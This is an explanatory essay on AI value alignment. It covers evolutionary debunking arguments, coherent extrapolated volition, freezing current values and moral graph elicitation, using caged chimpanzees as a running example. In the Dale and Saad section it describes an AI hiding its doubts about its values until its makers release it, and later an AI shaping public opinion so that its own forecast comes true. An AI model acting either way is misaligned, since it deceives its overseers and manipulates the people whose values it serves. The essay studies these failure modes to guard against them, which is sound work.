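A realist could reply that people have criticised their inherited tendencies for thousands of years, and that such reflection can correct for evolution's influence. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, which selection also shaped. Her answer is strong if nearly all our starting judgements are unreliable, but if a fair number are sound, we could use them to find the unsound ones. For example, someone who hates being treated as property may come to see that nobody else should be treated that way. The realist would still have to explain why selection left those judgements sound.

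Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. If so, there are no independent truths about value for evolution to have missed, and the origin of our values is no reason to distrust all of them. If Street is right, an AI that studied the process that produces human values would be studying what makes things valuable. If her four premises are true but realism is also true, it would mostly be studying a source of error.

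### How an AI might revise the values it learned

An AI that encounters these arguments could change its values, even if the arguments are unsound. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) begins with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Natural selection may have shaped our values in a similar way.

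Some debunking arguments target only a few values. According to one, people favour their own species because of tribal instincts that have nothing to do with moral truth. An AI that accepted this argument might stop favouring humans, for example by freeing captive chimpanzees, and keep the rest of its values. Other arguments target every moral value, and an AI that accepted one of these would have little basis for deciding what to do. It couldn't even decide to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, because that decision would also rest on a value judgement.

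Dale and Saad describe several ways this could go wrong. An AI that had rightly learned to reject favouritism towards humans might also reject a mother's special concern for her own child, since that looks tribal too. An AI that found some of its values hard to satisfy might seek out arguments against them. It might also distrust all its values because people had chosen them for it. And it could hide its doubts until its makers released it, as a child in a strict religious family might keep quiet until she leaves home.

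Keeping the AI ignorant of these arguments probably wouldn't help, because their premises are scattered through biology and philosophy. An AI that noticed a gap in its knowledge might also infer that somebody was hiding a good argument. Its makers could train it to respond well to the arguments, but experts disagree about what a good response is. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem either, because an AI that inferred someone's values perfectly could still abandon them later.

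Dale and Saad offer no experiments. The human evidence is mildly reassuring, since biologists who can explain why selection favours parental love still love their children. But an AI might be more easily moved by argument than a parent is. Anthropic's models behaved much better after training on reasons for good conduct, and a model that behaves well because of reasons may be more vulnerable to a clever argument against those reasons. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be fairly easy.

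Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err towards changing its values too little, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous one safe. They also want people to be able to correct the AI's mistakes, and they suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks instead of to a single AI. In their example, one copy of GPT-4 plays a utilitarian, another a deontologist (who believes in duties that hold whatever the consequences) and a third a defender of common sense. Researchers give them invented evidence that humans evolved to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The three then vote on whether to kill somebody for a slightly larger budget, and can act only if all agree.

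How much this helps depends on how independent the members are. If an argument has an independent 10% chance of misleading each member, it misleads all three only once in 1,000 times. But three copies of the same model share most of their weaknesses, even in different roles, so the real figure could be much closer to 10%. Dale and Saad suggest also varying the members' designs and training data. They acknowledge that the parliament would suit only decisions where doing nothing is fairly safe, so it would not suit driving on a motorway.

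### Tracking values that keep changing

Doing nothing about values also has a downside, because the process that produces them is still running. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a scenario in which the ancient Greeks built a superintelligent AI and told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. They would have been sincere, and everyone born since would have had to live with the result. An AI built today would have to choose among the values people have now, those they had before, and those they will have later. Even past values could be the best choice if something had recently corrupted the present ones.

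An AI could follow people's values as they change, but it would also help to change them. Suppose it promises to do whatever most people will want done about the cages in thirty years. If it forecasts that 70% will accept them, it leaves them in place, children see them on school trips, and 70% grow up accepting them. If it forecasts 30%, it opens the cages, children grow up thinking of them as barbaric, and only 30% accept them. The numbers are invented, but both forecasts come true in this example, so the AI could choose whichever future was more convenient and still say correctly that it had predicted public opinion.

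Asking what people would come to think without the AI avoids this circle, but the answer might not be worth following. As Arbital notes, people left to themselves might accidentally alter their own brains until they felt nothing but bliss. A change in values isn't always an improvement, so an AI needs some way to tell which changes to follow.

### Freezing current values

The simplest policy is to record what people value today and stick to it. An AI would then have little to gain by influencing people, since later changes in their views would not alter its instructions. The policy also fits Dale and Saad's advice to err on the side of changing too little.

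It matters a great deal whether the AI records people's verdicts or the values behind them, as it does with landowners' rights over the air above their fields. If the AI stores only people's approval of the cages, it will keep the cages even after everybody has learned that the chimpanzees are miserable.

But moral change sometimes takes more than learning new facts. A slaveholder could know that the people he owned were suffering and still care too little to free them. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suspects we are making similar mistakes now. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that might one day horrify us as slavery does.

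### Extrapolating what people would want

In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to all of humanity. An AI following CEV works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It then acts where these wishes agree.

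A woman who approves of the laboratory may believe that chimpanzees barely notice their cages. She may also wish she were kinder, and twenty years of argument with other people might change her mind in ways she can't foresee. The AI tries to predict how all this would change her wishes. Yudkowsky uses three measures to judge how far to trust such a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable her later wishes are, "muddle" is how much they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to her now. A prediction with a large distance should count more as a warning than as an instruction. If our remote descendants would adore cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that may be a good reason to avoid destroying all the cheesecake, but not a good reason to make everyone eat it.

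Yudkowsky says that under CEV, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of people might give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%. This matters for the chimpanzees, who get no say of their own. Arbital's description of CEV leaves out other mammals because including them might be a mistake and their extrapolated wishes could be very strange. According to Arbital, a small group of people who care strongly about animals would probably be enough to protect them, since few others would gain much from hurting them.

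But a rule that lets a determined minority protect animals might also let a cruel minority threaten everyone else. One version has people bargain over the future and, if they fail to agree, picks one of them at random as dictator. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in it, which Yudkowsky accepted in a 2023 addition to the Arbital page. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for the rest, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If the bargaining fails, the expected result is

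0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is worse than getting nothing at all. Everyone else would then do better to hand over all their resources than to let the bargaining fail.

The majority could instead be the group with objectionable values. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would be happy to own artificial minds as slaves. It suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors separately and giving the result a veto. This might protect the artificial minds, but it would give the AI's builders special power over humanity's future, which CEV was meant to avoid.

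Extrapolated wishes also may not converge. Dearnaley doubts that anyone without superhuman intelligence could tell whether the process reaches a limit, or whether there is only one. People who hear the same two good arguments in a different order might reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be several stable endpoints, and that the programmers' choices, or even a bird singing outside their window, could determine which one humanity reaches. He would be content with any of them that was a nice place to live. He also admits that CEV's output would help shape the future it is supposed to be based on, and that he hasn't solved this problem.

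Under Arbital's proposal, the AI would leave alone any subject on which people's extrapolated wishes conflict. If they conflicted on everything, that would mean the designers had chosen a bad definition of extrapolation. Leaving a subject alone is sensible when people disagree about pizza toppings, which is Arbital's example, but if they disagree about whether to free the laboratory's chimpanzees, the chimpanzees stay in their cages. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, treats partial agreement combined with trade or compromise as the most likely route to a very good future. For the chimpanzees, that might mean that people who want them freed pay the laboratory to use other methods.

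### Asking people which values are wiser

CEV relies on a prediction that nobody can check. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that CEV treats people as black boxes, and propose asking people about their values instead. In their method, moral graph elicitation, a chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult situation, asking what they would pay attention to when choosing and which of those things matter for their own sake. The result is a "values card", which is much more specific than a word like "honesty".

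Participants then compare cards. In this method, one value is wiser than another if someone who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, either because it clarifies what was important about the other or because it balances the other against something else. A scientist at the laboratory might begin with "look for treatments that relieve suffering", and another participant might offer "relieve suffering without hiding the cost from myself". GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from the first value to the second, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most agree that the person did, the link goes into the moral graph. An algorithm first used to rank web pages then finds the wisest values for each kind of situation. It passes support along the links, so a vote for value A over value B also helps any value that people consider wiser than A.

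Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The topics were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who wouldn't do his homework, and the weapons used by the rioters of January 6. The method produced 85 distinct values and 100 links, and the votes formed only one small loop. About 97% of participants produced a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. When participants saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought its position was fair.

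The method may also identify expertise without anyone choosing the experts. Women who had considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "informed autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose towards the top of the ranking, although its rank fell slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one subject.

The judgements of wisdom are the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change in values would look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A simple check would be to have GPT-4 write equally good stories that present the reverse change as wise. If participants approved of those too, they would be judging the writing rather than the change. Having an AI write the stories also brings back the problem of influence,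 because the AI helps decide which values people judge to be wiser.

Participants endorsed nearly the same share of the cards they saw from their own scenario (38.2%) as from other scenarios (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it would also happen if the cards were agreeable enough to suit almost any situation. The study took place in only one country, and the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph. They also warn that the method may do badly where no human has yet become wise.

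Slavery is a useful test of all three policies because hardly anyone now doubts that it is wrong. The table describes how Americans might have used each policy in 1800.

| Policy | What could have ended slavery | What could have preserved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze current values | Recording broad principles about freedom and applying them to everyone | Recording the laws and opinions of the day |
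| Extrapolate | Including enslaved people, and slaveholders who would have changed their minds after long reflection | Slaveholders who would never have changed their minds, so that the AI left the subject alone |
| Ask which values are wiser | Interviewing enslaved people and convincing most participants that their values were wiser | Leaving them out, or a majority that preferred the slaveholders' values |

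Checking the extrapolated future before acting on it might not have helped. Yudkowsky considers letting one person look at that future and stop the AI if it seems terrible. But he points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to such marriages.

### Reflection as an evolved trait

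Dearnaley argues that correction is already part of the process that produces human values, which would mean that an AI does not have to choose between copying the process and correcting its results. People like sugar and fat, but they also put warning labels on food and nag their friends about their health, and most want this kind of help. He thinks it is adaptive for members of an intelligent species to override an instinct when they realise it is against their interests. If so, an accurate account of G would have to include people's habit of criticising their own values, and an AI that extrapolated those values would be continuing something people already do.

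This is a good reason to expect people to welcome some extrapolation, but it doesn't bridge Hume's gap between what is and what ought to be. The fact that humans evolved to reflect doesn't show that they should, since they also evolved to form hostile tribes. It doesn't answer Street's objection either, because an evolved habit of reflection still has to start from evolved values.

Dearnaley wants the AI to discuss with people what they would say if they knew more and were better adapted to modern life. He would perhaps stop this process at some point without waiting to see whether it converges. That would keep the results recognisable, but somebody has to choose when to stop. People might decide to give the chimpanzees larger cages after a little reflection, but to free them after a lot more.
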